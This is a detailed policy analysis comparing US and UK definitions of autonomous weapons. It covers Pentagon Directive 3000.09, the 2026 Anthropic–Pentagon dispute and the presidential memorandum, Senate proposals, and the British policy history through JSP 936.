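Horowitz used that phrase when he presented the new text to reporters. He added that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", which was also true of the old one. In its 2023 review, Human Rights Watch also found that the new version "revises, but does not radically change" the policy, but it argued that the Pentagon should have changed more. By then, the group counted more than 70 countries that wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions, and the directive still prohibited nothing outright.

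Several of Human Rights Watch's objections concern wording, and some are stronger than others. The Pentagon replaced "shall" with "will" throughout the directive, which the group saw as a possible loss of legal force. An official told campaigners that the change followed the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall". The directive still uses "must" for the approvals, so this objection is weak.

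The rewrite also removed the word "control" from the directive's language on hacking. The 2012 text repeatedly mentioned "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 text refers to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The official said that the old word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. American diplomats had also spent years opposing the term "human control" in Geneva, which may be another reason the Pentagon wanted the word out of its own directive. The new phrase is, if anything, broader, because an intruder can interfere with a weapon without taking it over. The directive still uses "control" where it matters most, in the definition that requires an operator to control the decision to select targets.

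Human Rights Watch also objected to the new definition of an "unintended engagement". The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that nobody meant to target, while the 2023 version covers force "against" them. The group feared that a weapon that hit its intended target but wrecked nearby civilian infrastructure would no longer count as having failed. The official replied that the department meant to broaden the term. Both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows, so the new definition would often still cover the group's example, though it may not cover lesser unintended damage.

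The review says much less about the exemptions. It mentions that the Pentagon loosened the rules for weapons that attack equipment, and allows that an exception for defence against sudden attacks "may be legitimate". That description fits the old exemption well enough, but the new one for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles is not limited to sudden attacks.

Horowitz's description fits the core definition, the human judgment standard and the two-stage review, which the rewrite left in place, but not supervised weapons that operate away from people. A gun that selects vehicles or aircraft in defence of a crewless ship used to need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before development and again before use. The rewrite removed both requirements in January 2023. As in 2012, senior officials may approve weapons that select people on their own, and the deputy secretary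 can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

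## The United States in 2025 and 2026: the order to revise the directive

The 2023 directive limits what the Pentagon may build and field. By 2025 the Pentagon was also buying AI models from companies that had set their own limits on how the models could be used. That July it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Anthropic's usage policy did not allow customers to develop or design weapons with its model, Claude. In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove limits of this kind, and in June the president ordered it to revise the 2023 directive.

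### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. In a speech that month he complained that the department worked on committee cycles of "months and years". NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that he argued moving too slowly was a bigger danger to the country than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users want.

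"Lawful" is a broad test. Congress has not banned autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit them either. Directive 3000.09 is only a policy, which the department can amend or waive. A vendor that agrees to any lawful use therefore agrees to the use of its model in any autonomous weapon the Pentagon approves under the version of the directive then in force.

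### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic offered to adapt its policy for the military but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. This objection is narrower than the one behind the campaign for a ban, because more reliable models would remove it.

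Anthropic and the Pentagon used different terms. Directive 3000.09 has no category of "fully autonomous" weapons, and its definition of autonomous weapons includes those that an operator supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with the human out of the loop and classifies supervised weapons separately, as "on the loop". If Anthropic meant the words in that sense, its refusal did not cover the supervised guns and interceptors that defend American ships and bases. The Pentagon did not need to define the term, since "all lawful purposes" covers every category.

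The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any comparable model, into an autonomous weapon. Reporters have described other military uses. Claude reportedly played a part in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. It also reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is decision support, in which software proposes or ranks targets and people approve them. The directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so its definitions did not cover Claude's reported work.

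On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on 9 March, in California and in Washington, and the two courts have since reached different results on parallel designations under different laws:

- **California:** a district court temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In August it found the designation before it to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.
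- **Washington:** the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Neither that reasoning nor the finding of retaliation depends on what counts as a fully autonomous weapon.

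### The June memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It tells the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and it rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. In one sentence, it also requires the "Secretary of War" (the administration's other title for the defense secretary) to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that.

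The stated reason for yearly reviews is the speed at which AI is changing. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, similarly told NOTUS that a policy on this technology would be out of date within six months. But under the old ten-year cycle, most developers could assume that the definitions would not change while they built a weapon. With yearly revisions, a weapon could pass its first senior review under one definition and face the second, often years later, under another.

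The memorandum does not define an autonomous weapon or mention human judgment. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. It requires the new directive to be consistent with its general policy on AI, which can support either a looser or a stricter text. One passage calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the senior review might count as one. Another requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which might justify keeping the review. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action "as needed". An unsupervised weapon could hardly meet that definition if the Pentagon applied it to each attack, but almost any weapon could if the Pentagon applied it only between missions.

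The memorandum's clauses on vendors are more definite. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the forces depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observers largely saw the contract rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

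If the Pentagon enforces these clauses, vendors lose most of their power to keep their models out of weapons. The remaining limits are the law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's directive, which the same memorandum ordered the department to rewrite within three months.

### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of revising the directive so quickly. He credited the 2023 text with making sure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. His main concern was friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. He argued that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights after an accident there, and that an enemy who understood this might manipulate a hastily fielded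 weapon to cause one.

He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. Among other things, he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that enemy strategy, whether it briefs allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office created in late 2025 to advance such weapons, has staff working on civilian harm. The first question was how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which the 2023 directive does not cover. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

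### The deadline passes

News and web searches on 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no updated directive, so the 2023 glossary is the latest public one.

The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a text without publishing it, since the memorandum does not require publication and separately orders a classified annex. Congress would probably know of such a text, because a law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and to describe and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service. A later law requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

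Meanwhile the Pentagon has been building the organisation that will use these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns the directive.

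There is also some evidence on how closely developers follow the department's existing guidance on responsible AI, part of which the 2023 directive incorporated. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, including software that identifies targets. Four of the officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, NPR reported. Ten officials are too few to show how common this is among more than 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

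### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee instead tried to write the standard into law. On 10 June it finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added a list of requirements for the weapons. The text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The right-hand column below follows the Arms Control Association's account.

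| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee text (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human part in the use of force | Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel must exercise it; commanders and operators hold "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Supervision by an operator | A condition for some exemptions from senior review | Systems must allow it |
| Stopping an attack | The weapon stops or asks for input if it cannot finish within set limits | Systems must include a means of intervention or termination |
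| Return to manual control | No general rule | Fail-safe mechanisms |
| Records | Technology and data that relevant staff can audit | Records of target selection data and logic |
| Accidents and near misses | Monitoring of each weapon | A central repository of incidents |
| Nuclear weapons | No rule | No AI or autonomy in a decision to launch or detonate |
| Senior review | Required by policy | Required by law |

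The supervision requirement could change what the Pentagon may build. Under the directive, senior officials can approve a drone that searches for radars unsupervised, far beyond radio range. A law requiring supervision and a means of termination would seem to rule out that drone, along with any weapon designed to keep choosing targets after the enemy has jammed its link. The Pentagon's lawyers might argue that a drone "allows" supervision as long as it has a radio, whether or not the radio works over the target. The requirement's effect would also depend on which systems the final text covered. Many homing missiles take no orders after launch, so a supervision rule that included semi-autonomous weapons would cause problems for the armed forces.

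Reporters disagreed about whether the text defines human judgment. The Arms Control Association read the list as elaborating a principle that had lacked a clear definition, while NOTUS found that the bill did not spell out what the judgment would look like. The list mostly describes features of the equipment. It does not state what a person must know about a target, or how long they must have to think, before approving an attack. In Geneva in 2018, the United States gave the example of an operator who approves every recommendation by reflex. An operator could do that with a weapon that has every item on the list.

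Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried about a new directive than interested in what Congress might do, since he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought a law that put people at the centre of decisions to use force could make a difference. A statute would also stay in force when the secretary changes, which a directive might not.

The House Armed Services Committee had approved a less detailed version of the defence bill on 5 June. It tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the answers to the department. The Senate's bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June, and in July the Arms Control Association described its path through the full Congress as uncertain. The Senate's bill would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, but Hegseth has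 since announced his own. Under the memo that Vincent obtained in November, the secretary would delegate his existing powers if Congress passed no legislation on the new command.

### The targeting doctrine

Joint doctrine, which is separate from the directive, guides commanders and staffs from all the services in planning operations and choosing targets. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in 2026, and Bloomberg reported the change in June after seeing internal documents. Russian outlets relayed the story. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) credits Bloomberg, and *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives more detail.

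According to Sputnik, humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik also reported that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require the military to use fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the revision to several years of study. Sputnik's wording is translated, and a Russian state agency may want to make American plans sound alarming, so its exact phrases deserve less weight than the distinction between systems in which humans initiate actions and those in which AI does.

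An officer who asks software for possible targets and approves one of them has started the action. If the software starts the process and the officer can only stop it, the officer's job is closer to that of a sailor supervising a ship's automatic gun. The directive classes such guns as operator-supervised autonomous weapons, but it has no category for targeting software that is not part of a weapon. Part of the shift envisaged in the doctrine could therefore happen without a change to any definition in the directive.

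### "Always in the loop"

While Congress was asking what the new directive would say, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, according to the existing Directive 3000.09, operators have always been in the loop whenever the military uses autonomy.

The Department of Defense directive requires human judgment in the use of a weapon, but it does not require a person to approve each target before the weapon fires, which is what "in the loop" usually means. The directive does not use that phrase. The Congressional Research Service states that the human judgment requirement "does not mean that such systems are operating with a human in the loop". According to the service, a person must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

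The official's statement is easier to defend if "critical operational decisions" means the decision to send the weapon out, but in that sense a person is in the loop for every weapon. Article 36, a British group, made this complaint in 2013 about ministers who promised "human control". In the usual sense of "in the loop", the statement is wrong even about old equipment, because an automatic ship's gun fires without waiting for approval while a sailor watches. Two American officers made a similar mistake in 2021, but this one was in an official answer to the press about the directive that the department had been ordered to rewrite.

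It may be true, more narrowly, that the United States has not deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says there are no known reports that it has, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied it. The article also says the natural reading of the directive is that the military does not currently authorise such weapons. That reading is too generous, because the directive leaves the decision to three senior officials. If the Pentagon did write "always in the loop" into the new directive, and meant it, the directive would be far stricter than either earlier version and would forbid the automatic modes of the Pentagon's own missile defences.

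### Counting the software as the weapon

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper that the Washington research institute CSIS published after the memorandum, argues that the update will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon. The paper points out that the directive's test depends on what a system does, and argues that software can meet that test as well as a drone can. Its proposed definition covers both an agent built into a munition and software that commands munitions, if they can select and engage targets on their own once activated.

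The argument draws largely on the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. A single small drone can require three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, and coordinates them through Delta, a system that combines reports from drones, satellites and other sensors into a shared picture. CSIS expects such software eventually to choose targets and assign weapons to them. Each drone might then look semi-autonomous, because it would only follow an order to hit one target, even though software elsewhere had chosen that target.

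This identifies a weakness in the 2023 definitions, which usually focus on the object that flies. But the paper calls for the United States to build this software quickly and start experimenting with autonomy now, and does not present its definition mainly as a restraint. It justifies the urgency by claiming that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, although it states earlier that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone and that Russia has only come closest.

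The CSIS proposal is also inconsistent about which systems it would cover. Its formal definition requires software that selects and engages targets without further intervention, which would exclude programs that recommend targets for an officer to approve, as AI reportedly did in Iran. But CSIS also says the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a program that sorts intelligence photographs. The two versions would send very different numbers of systems to senior review.

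Even the narrower version would be hard to administer. An approved weapon needs a new senior review whenever it changes substantially. Software that directs every drone in a force has no fixed list of targets or missions, and its developers may change it constantly, so officials would have to review it repeatedly or treat most changes as minor. A service might also argue that approval of the software as a weapon covered each new drone connected to it, and so avoid separate reviews.

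It is also uncertain how much of this needs a new definition. The Aegis system on American warships already joins radars, computers and missiles, and its targeting software is part of the weapon system. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, so officials could partly carry out the CSIS proposal by stating that software which selects targets and sends weapons to attack them is part of the weapon system. Software that only advises people would still need a separate rule.

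Just Security agrees that the directive has no clear place for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, but it would tighten the present definitions and keep their structure. Its best example concerns the "specific target group", the term that separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander selected that formation, but the drones would now have to search the area for single tanks and decide which had belonged to it. The 2023 glossary does not settle whether the scattered tanks are still a specific target group.

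## The United Kingdom: from machines that understand intent to no definition

The American arguments over scattered tanks and targeting software arise because the US definition covers weapons that armed forces can buy. For most of the 2010s the British definition covered none of these, because the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand what a commander wants. Ministers promised not to build such machines. By 2023 the government no longer had a working definition of autonomous weapons, and it has since refused to adopt one.

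### Automated or autonomous

In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, 2011), a discussion paper on drones, the UK Ministry of Defence distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to sensor readings by following preset rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to work out how to bring about a desired result. It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a person may still be overseeing it.

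The ministry's explanation required more than its definition did. Autonomous aircraft would "in effect, be self-aware", would respond to events at least as well as a crewed aircraft, and would need a human level of understanding of a situation. No drone in service or in development qualified. The ministry expected future systems with very complex rules to look autonomous and people to describe them that way. Staff were to keep calling such a system automated as long as somebody could show that it followed rules or instructions and lacked human understanding.

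The ministry's two definitions leave a gap that mattered little in 2011. A program that learns to recognise tanks from thousands of photographs doesn't follow rules written by a person, and its makers can't always predict its output, so it doesn't literally count as automated. It doesn't literally count as autonomous either, because it doesn't understand a commander's intent. The ministry would presumably still have called it automated because it fell so far short of human understanding.

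The ministry had practical reasons for separating the terms. Manufacturers used them interchangeably, sometimes for the same aircraft, and the ministry wanted simple definitions for its own staff. It published the paper almost 20 months before Human Rights Watch called for a ban, so it can hardly have worded it to escape that campaign. But it did consider public opinion. In the same chapter, it warns staff that "unmanned" can leave an uninformed audience worried about how much control people have, and suggests "remotely piloted" as a better term for journalists.

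### A narrower promise

In the 2011 paper, the ministry described a drone that searches an area for one type of target and fires based on data from its own sensors, and thought it could be legal. Under the ministry's definition, the drone would count as automated however many targets it chose, because it would only be following rules about what to look for. The current American directive would class it as autonomous.

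The two governments even label the same gun differently. Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles and shells, fits the American class of supervised autonomous weapons, while the British ministry called it "fully automated". The ministry said its lawyers had accepted the gun because nobody can react in time to a shell already in the air, and because the damage a base would suffer without it justified the expected harm to bystanders.

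In the 2011 paper, the ministry also said it had no intention at the time of developing "systems that operate without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". This promise did not depend on the word "autonomous", so it would seem to cover the searching drone if nobody approved its shots.

By 2017 the promise had narrowed. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2, 2017), the doctrine publication that replaced the paper, kept both definitions almost word for word. In it the ministry wrote that Britain did not possess "fully autonomous weapon systems" and had no intention of developing them, and made clear that it meant machines able to understand higher-level intent. It added that these did not exist and were not likely to for many years, if at all. The ministry had earlier made a commitment about the human part in firing, and now it promised only not to build something that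 nobody could build. Ministers could keep giving Parliament the assurance one of them had given in June 2013, and it would stay true whatever the forces bought in the meantime.

The ministry now described its definitions as tied to its policy on autonomous weapons and its interpretation of international law. It said it did not want autonomous weapons because they could limit the decisions open to commanders and politicians. It preferred "increasing automation, not autonomy".

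The 2017 publication separately guaranteed that the operation of every British weapon would "always be under human control". The ministry acknowledged that some defensive systems have automatic modes, but said a person always sets the parameters. By that standard, a drone that searches for targets is under human control if someone has set the area it searches and listed what it may attack.

In one stricter passage, the ministry reasoned that on long missions in complex surroundings, whoever is legally responsible must supervise the aircraft throughout, so any armed system would need a two-way data link. In 2011 it had added that the link might not have to be continuous. Even so, the need for a link is hard to reconcile with a drone built to keep hunting after an enemy has permanently jammed its radio. However, the ministry presented this need as an inference and has since withdrawn the publication.

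Article 36, which had asked for "meaningful human control" in 2013, thought the promise not to develop autonomous weapons meant little. In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, the group called the definition "far-fetched" and argued that it left developers free to build systems in which computers repeatedly choose targets.

### The Lords ask for a new definition

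The House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence took up the complaint in a report of April 2018, which found the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought this limited Britain's part in the international debate, weakened its claim to moral leadership and made it harder for states to agree on a common definition. It recommended that the government convene military and AI experts to write, within eight months, a definition the same as, or similar to, the one "used by the rest of the world".

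In its June 2018 reply to the criticism, the UK Government said the ministry had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system" because the expert group in Geneva had not yet agreed on a definition. It added that Britain would continue to take part in the group's meetings. A minister gave the same reason in a written answer published by Parallel Parliament.

The government was right that other countries did not share one definition that Britain could copy. But the committee had complained that the British wording was itself an obstacle to agreement, and the government replied that it would wait for agreement. Because the Geneva talks work by consensus, that could have meant waiting indefinitely. The government also did not argue in its reply that the definition was a good one.

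Inside the ministry the position was less rigid. In May 2018, between the committee's report and the government's reply, the ministry had published *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note on how people and robots might fight together. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), Article 36 drew attention to a short annex in which the ministry described three ways of using the word "autonomy":

- **Tactical and technical:** even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous.
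- **Ethical and legal:** the word implies agency, which no machine has or will have in the foreseeable future. The ministry placed its own definition here.
- **Relative:** autonomy is a machine's capability to accomplish a task, and planners weigh operation by AI against direct human control in the light of the risks and efficiencies.

The ministry found the relative sense more useful. Article 36 saw this as a subtle change that allowed officials to move away from the old definition without renouncing it, and credited pressure from parliamentarians. It advised the government to explain what human control it meant to keep over the choice of targets at particular places and times, rather than rush into a new definition. Four years later the ministry published a policy on the human role without a definition, but with much less detail than Article 36 had wanted.

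### Human involvement in place of a definition

The ministry published its Defence AI Strategy and a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), in June 2022. The strategy replaced the old division between automated and autonomous machines with a five-step scale, which UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) reproduces. At the first step, a person operates the machine. At the second, the system assists the operator. At the third, it carries out preset tasks that the operator starts. At the fourth, it performs an action the operator has selected, under supervision and in specified conditions. At the fifth, it makes independent decisions within goals that people have defined. None of these steps requires a machine to understand intent, so the searching drone, which could not count as autonomous in 2017, would sit high on the new scale.

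The scale only describes machines, but the policy statement requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The government opposes the creation and use of autonomous weapons that would operate without such involvement. The commitment therefore covers weapons that engineers could build now, which the 2017 promise did not.

The ministry set no fixed level of human involvement because it thought the right level depends on the circumstances. Its fullest explanation is in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (February 2024). The relevant circumstances include the purpose, the surroundings, the likely threats and the risks in how the system behaves. A battle at sea or a fast defence against air attack might justify more autonomy than fighting in a complicated urban area.

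The same document defines "human involvement" as all the points in a system's life at which qualified and authorised people use their judgment to influence, direct or limit what it does. Some of those people never deploy the weapon. The ministry's list of controls includes testing, operator training, setting parameters, monitoring performance, investigations after an attack and software updates.

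This is a realistic account of how people control complicated weapons, but every weapon that an armed force buys in the normal way has people at most of these points, since somebody tests it, trains the crew and sets its limits. Whether a weapon passes the test therefore depends entirely on what counts as "appropriate", and the published policy gives no example of a weapon that would fail. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is open to the same objection, although the United States also requires senior officials to review certain weapons.

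The British government also describes its aim as "meaningful human control", a phrase that American diplomats rejected as subjective. Article 36 originally used the phrase to require control over each individual attack, but the British government leaves out that requirement. In the British version, people exercise meaningful control through their involvement across the whole life of the system, so an officer who knows nothing about a particular target might still contribute to that control.

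According to Parallel Parliament, a member of the House of Lords asked in September 2022 how the ministry would elaborate on "context appropriate human involvement" to guide officials and officers on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. The ministry published its main directive on the subject more than two years later.

### Two definitions from the Lords

The House of Lords set up another committee in 2023, this time solely on AI in weapons. Its report, "Proceed with Caution", appeared on 1 December. The committee was surprised to find that Britain now had no working definition of autonomous weapons. The ministry had withdrawn the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with a general publication on air power. It told the committee that it was cautious about defining such terms because they had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". Although it had defended an overly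 narrow definition in 2018, it now said that such a definition could quickly become outdated and hinder the international talks.

Witnesses were divided on how much a definition mattered. Christian Enemark told the committee that officials seemed awkward about the term "autonomous weapons systems", according to a UK Parliament transcript, but he thought "context-appropriate human involvement" might gain some traction if somebody worked through its meaning. Noam Lubell, a law professor, preferred rules that apply to any system however people define it because, he said, some of the worrying steps, such as identifying objects, come earlier in the targeting process and may not involve a weapon. Palantir, a software company that sells to armed forces, described autonomy in its written evidence as minimising or removing direct human action or supervision in certain tasks, which is much closer to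 the American definition than to the old British one.

The committee sided with those who wanted a definition and proposed two. Once an operator activates a "fully" autonomous weapon, it can identify and select targets and use lethal force against them by itself. A "partially" autonomous weapon makes some of its own decisions, to varying degrees, in critical functions such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and attacking targets. The table compares these definitions with the earlier British texts.

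| Text | What the machine must do | Human role that must be absent | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine, 2017 | Understand higher-level intent and choose how to act on it | None, but the machine must not depend on oversight | Britain will not develop it as a weapon |
| Policy, 2022 | Identify, select and attack targets | None stated | Human involvement suited to the context |
| Lords, "fully" autonomous | Identify, select and engage targets with lethal force | Intervention after activation | Human control and compliance with the law of war |
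| Lords, "partially" autonomous | Make some decisions in critical functions | None stated | Human control and compliance with the law of war |

The proposed definition of "partially" autonomous weapons sets no minimum level of autonomy, so it could include a homing missile or a radar that labels aircraft for its crew. The words "lethal force" leave it unclear whether a gun that shoots only at incoming missiles would be fully autonomous. The committee did not propose banning either class. It wanted an international agreement that prohibits systems unable to comply with the law of war, and it wanted ministers to build meaningful human control into all other systems.

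The table also shows that the ministry's policy was already close to the committee's definition. Since 2022 the ministry had been applying a special requirement to weapons that identify, select and attack targets, so officials had to be able to recognise those weapons. The committee's definition of "fully" autonomous uses almost the same words but covers only weapons that do all this without further intervention.

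### The refusal of 2024

The government replied in February 2024 that it respected the committee's argument but did "not intend to adopt an official or operative definition" of autonomous weapons "at this time", and unlike before, it gave reasons.

The Ministry of Defence's main reason for not adopting a definition was that campaigners and some states tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument banning certain systems. It did not accuse the committee of wanting such an instrument, but it called the tendency a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. It argued that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate research in other countries while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves, so Britain had to keep its "freedom of action".

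That is a reason to oppose a treaty, and whether it is a good one depends on what the treaty would contain. It is a weaker reason to avoid a definition. The United States has had an official definition since 2012 and in November 2026 was still opposing a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, and Britain could refuse to join with or without its own definition. At most, a definition could add to the political pressure by making it easier for others to ask why particular British weapons should be legal.

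The ministry also objected that the proposed definitions describe what a system could do and ignore the controls on it, so a ban might cover a weapon that its users had prevented from acting autonomously. This is the better argument. The American directive also defines autonomous weapons by capability and has the same difficulty, but the Pentagon dealt with it through exemptions and reviews. The British objection is strong against a definition that triggers a ban. It is weaker against one that triggers a review or a report to Parliament, because officials would only have to check, at times, a weapon that turned out to be well controlled.

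Finally, the ministry argued that existing law already prohibits the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee. The law of war governs every attack, but Parliament cannot use it to identify which British weapons choose their own targets.

Britain was willing to help write international rules for autonomous weapons even though it would not define them at home. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on "autonomous weapon systems" in Geneva, including one on preventing those that by their nature cannot be used lawfully. Later that year it joined the consensus on a mandate for the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument.

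Peers returned to the subject on 19 April 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024), they discussed reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in Gaza, and the need for democratic endorsement of any autonomous weapon. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary who had spoken on autonomous weapons in the Lords in November 2018, stressed that the committee would have settled for a provisional definition. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records his complaint that without one, peers had to make "inferential leaps" about the government's approach. He understood that the government used NATO's definition of "autonomous", but thought this was only a small step forward because the definition did not explain words such as "desired", "goals" and "unpredictable".

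Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023), staff look for a definition first in the Concise Oxford English Dictionary, then in NATO's database of terms, and only then in the British supplement. The ministry therefore normally borrows NATO's terms instead of creating its own. Officials can also explain what "autonomous" means without the ministry having decided which weapons are autonomous.

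### What JSP 936 requires

In November 2024, four months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government, the Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that is binding across defence. The new government kept the old one's approach. *JSP 936 Part 1* bases the policy on meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement".

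The directive turns that into an instruction about design. The ministry expects that developers could build or modify a system based on any concept, or the larger set of systems around it, to ensure meaningful human control. It accepts that this may affect how the system performs or how the forces may operate it. A team designing the searching drone might have to shrink the search area, shorten the flight or add a data link. Because the directive treats every concept as fixable, it differs from a ban and from the American review, in which officials can refuse approval.

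JSP 936 adds duties that apply to AI of every kind. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, lists several of them:

- **Quality:** staff apply the ministry's quality policies, which includes protecting the integrity of data and meeting the ethical requirements.
- **Safety:** the safety case for a system covers the risks specific to AI.
- **Security:** teams design against attacks on the AI itself from the start.
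- **Suppliers:** companies show that they are competent and provide assurance about their products, including where the data came from.

Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is responsible for having processes, policies and means of escalation in place so that the organisation can show it has addressed each of the ethical principles.

Working without a definition of autonomous weapons has an advantage. These duties cover all military AI, so they apply without anyone having to decide whether a weapon is autonomous. They also cover software that recommends targets, which the American directive on autonomous weapons excludes.

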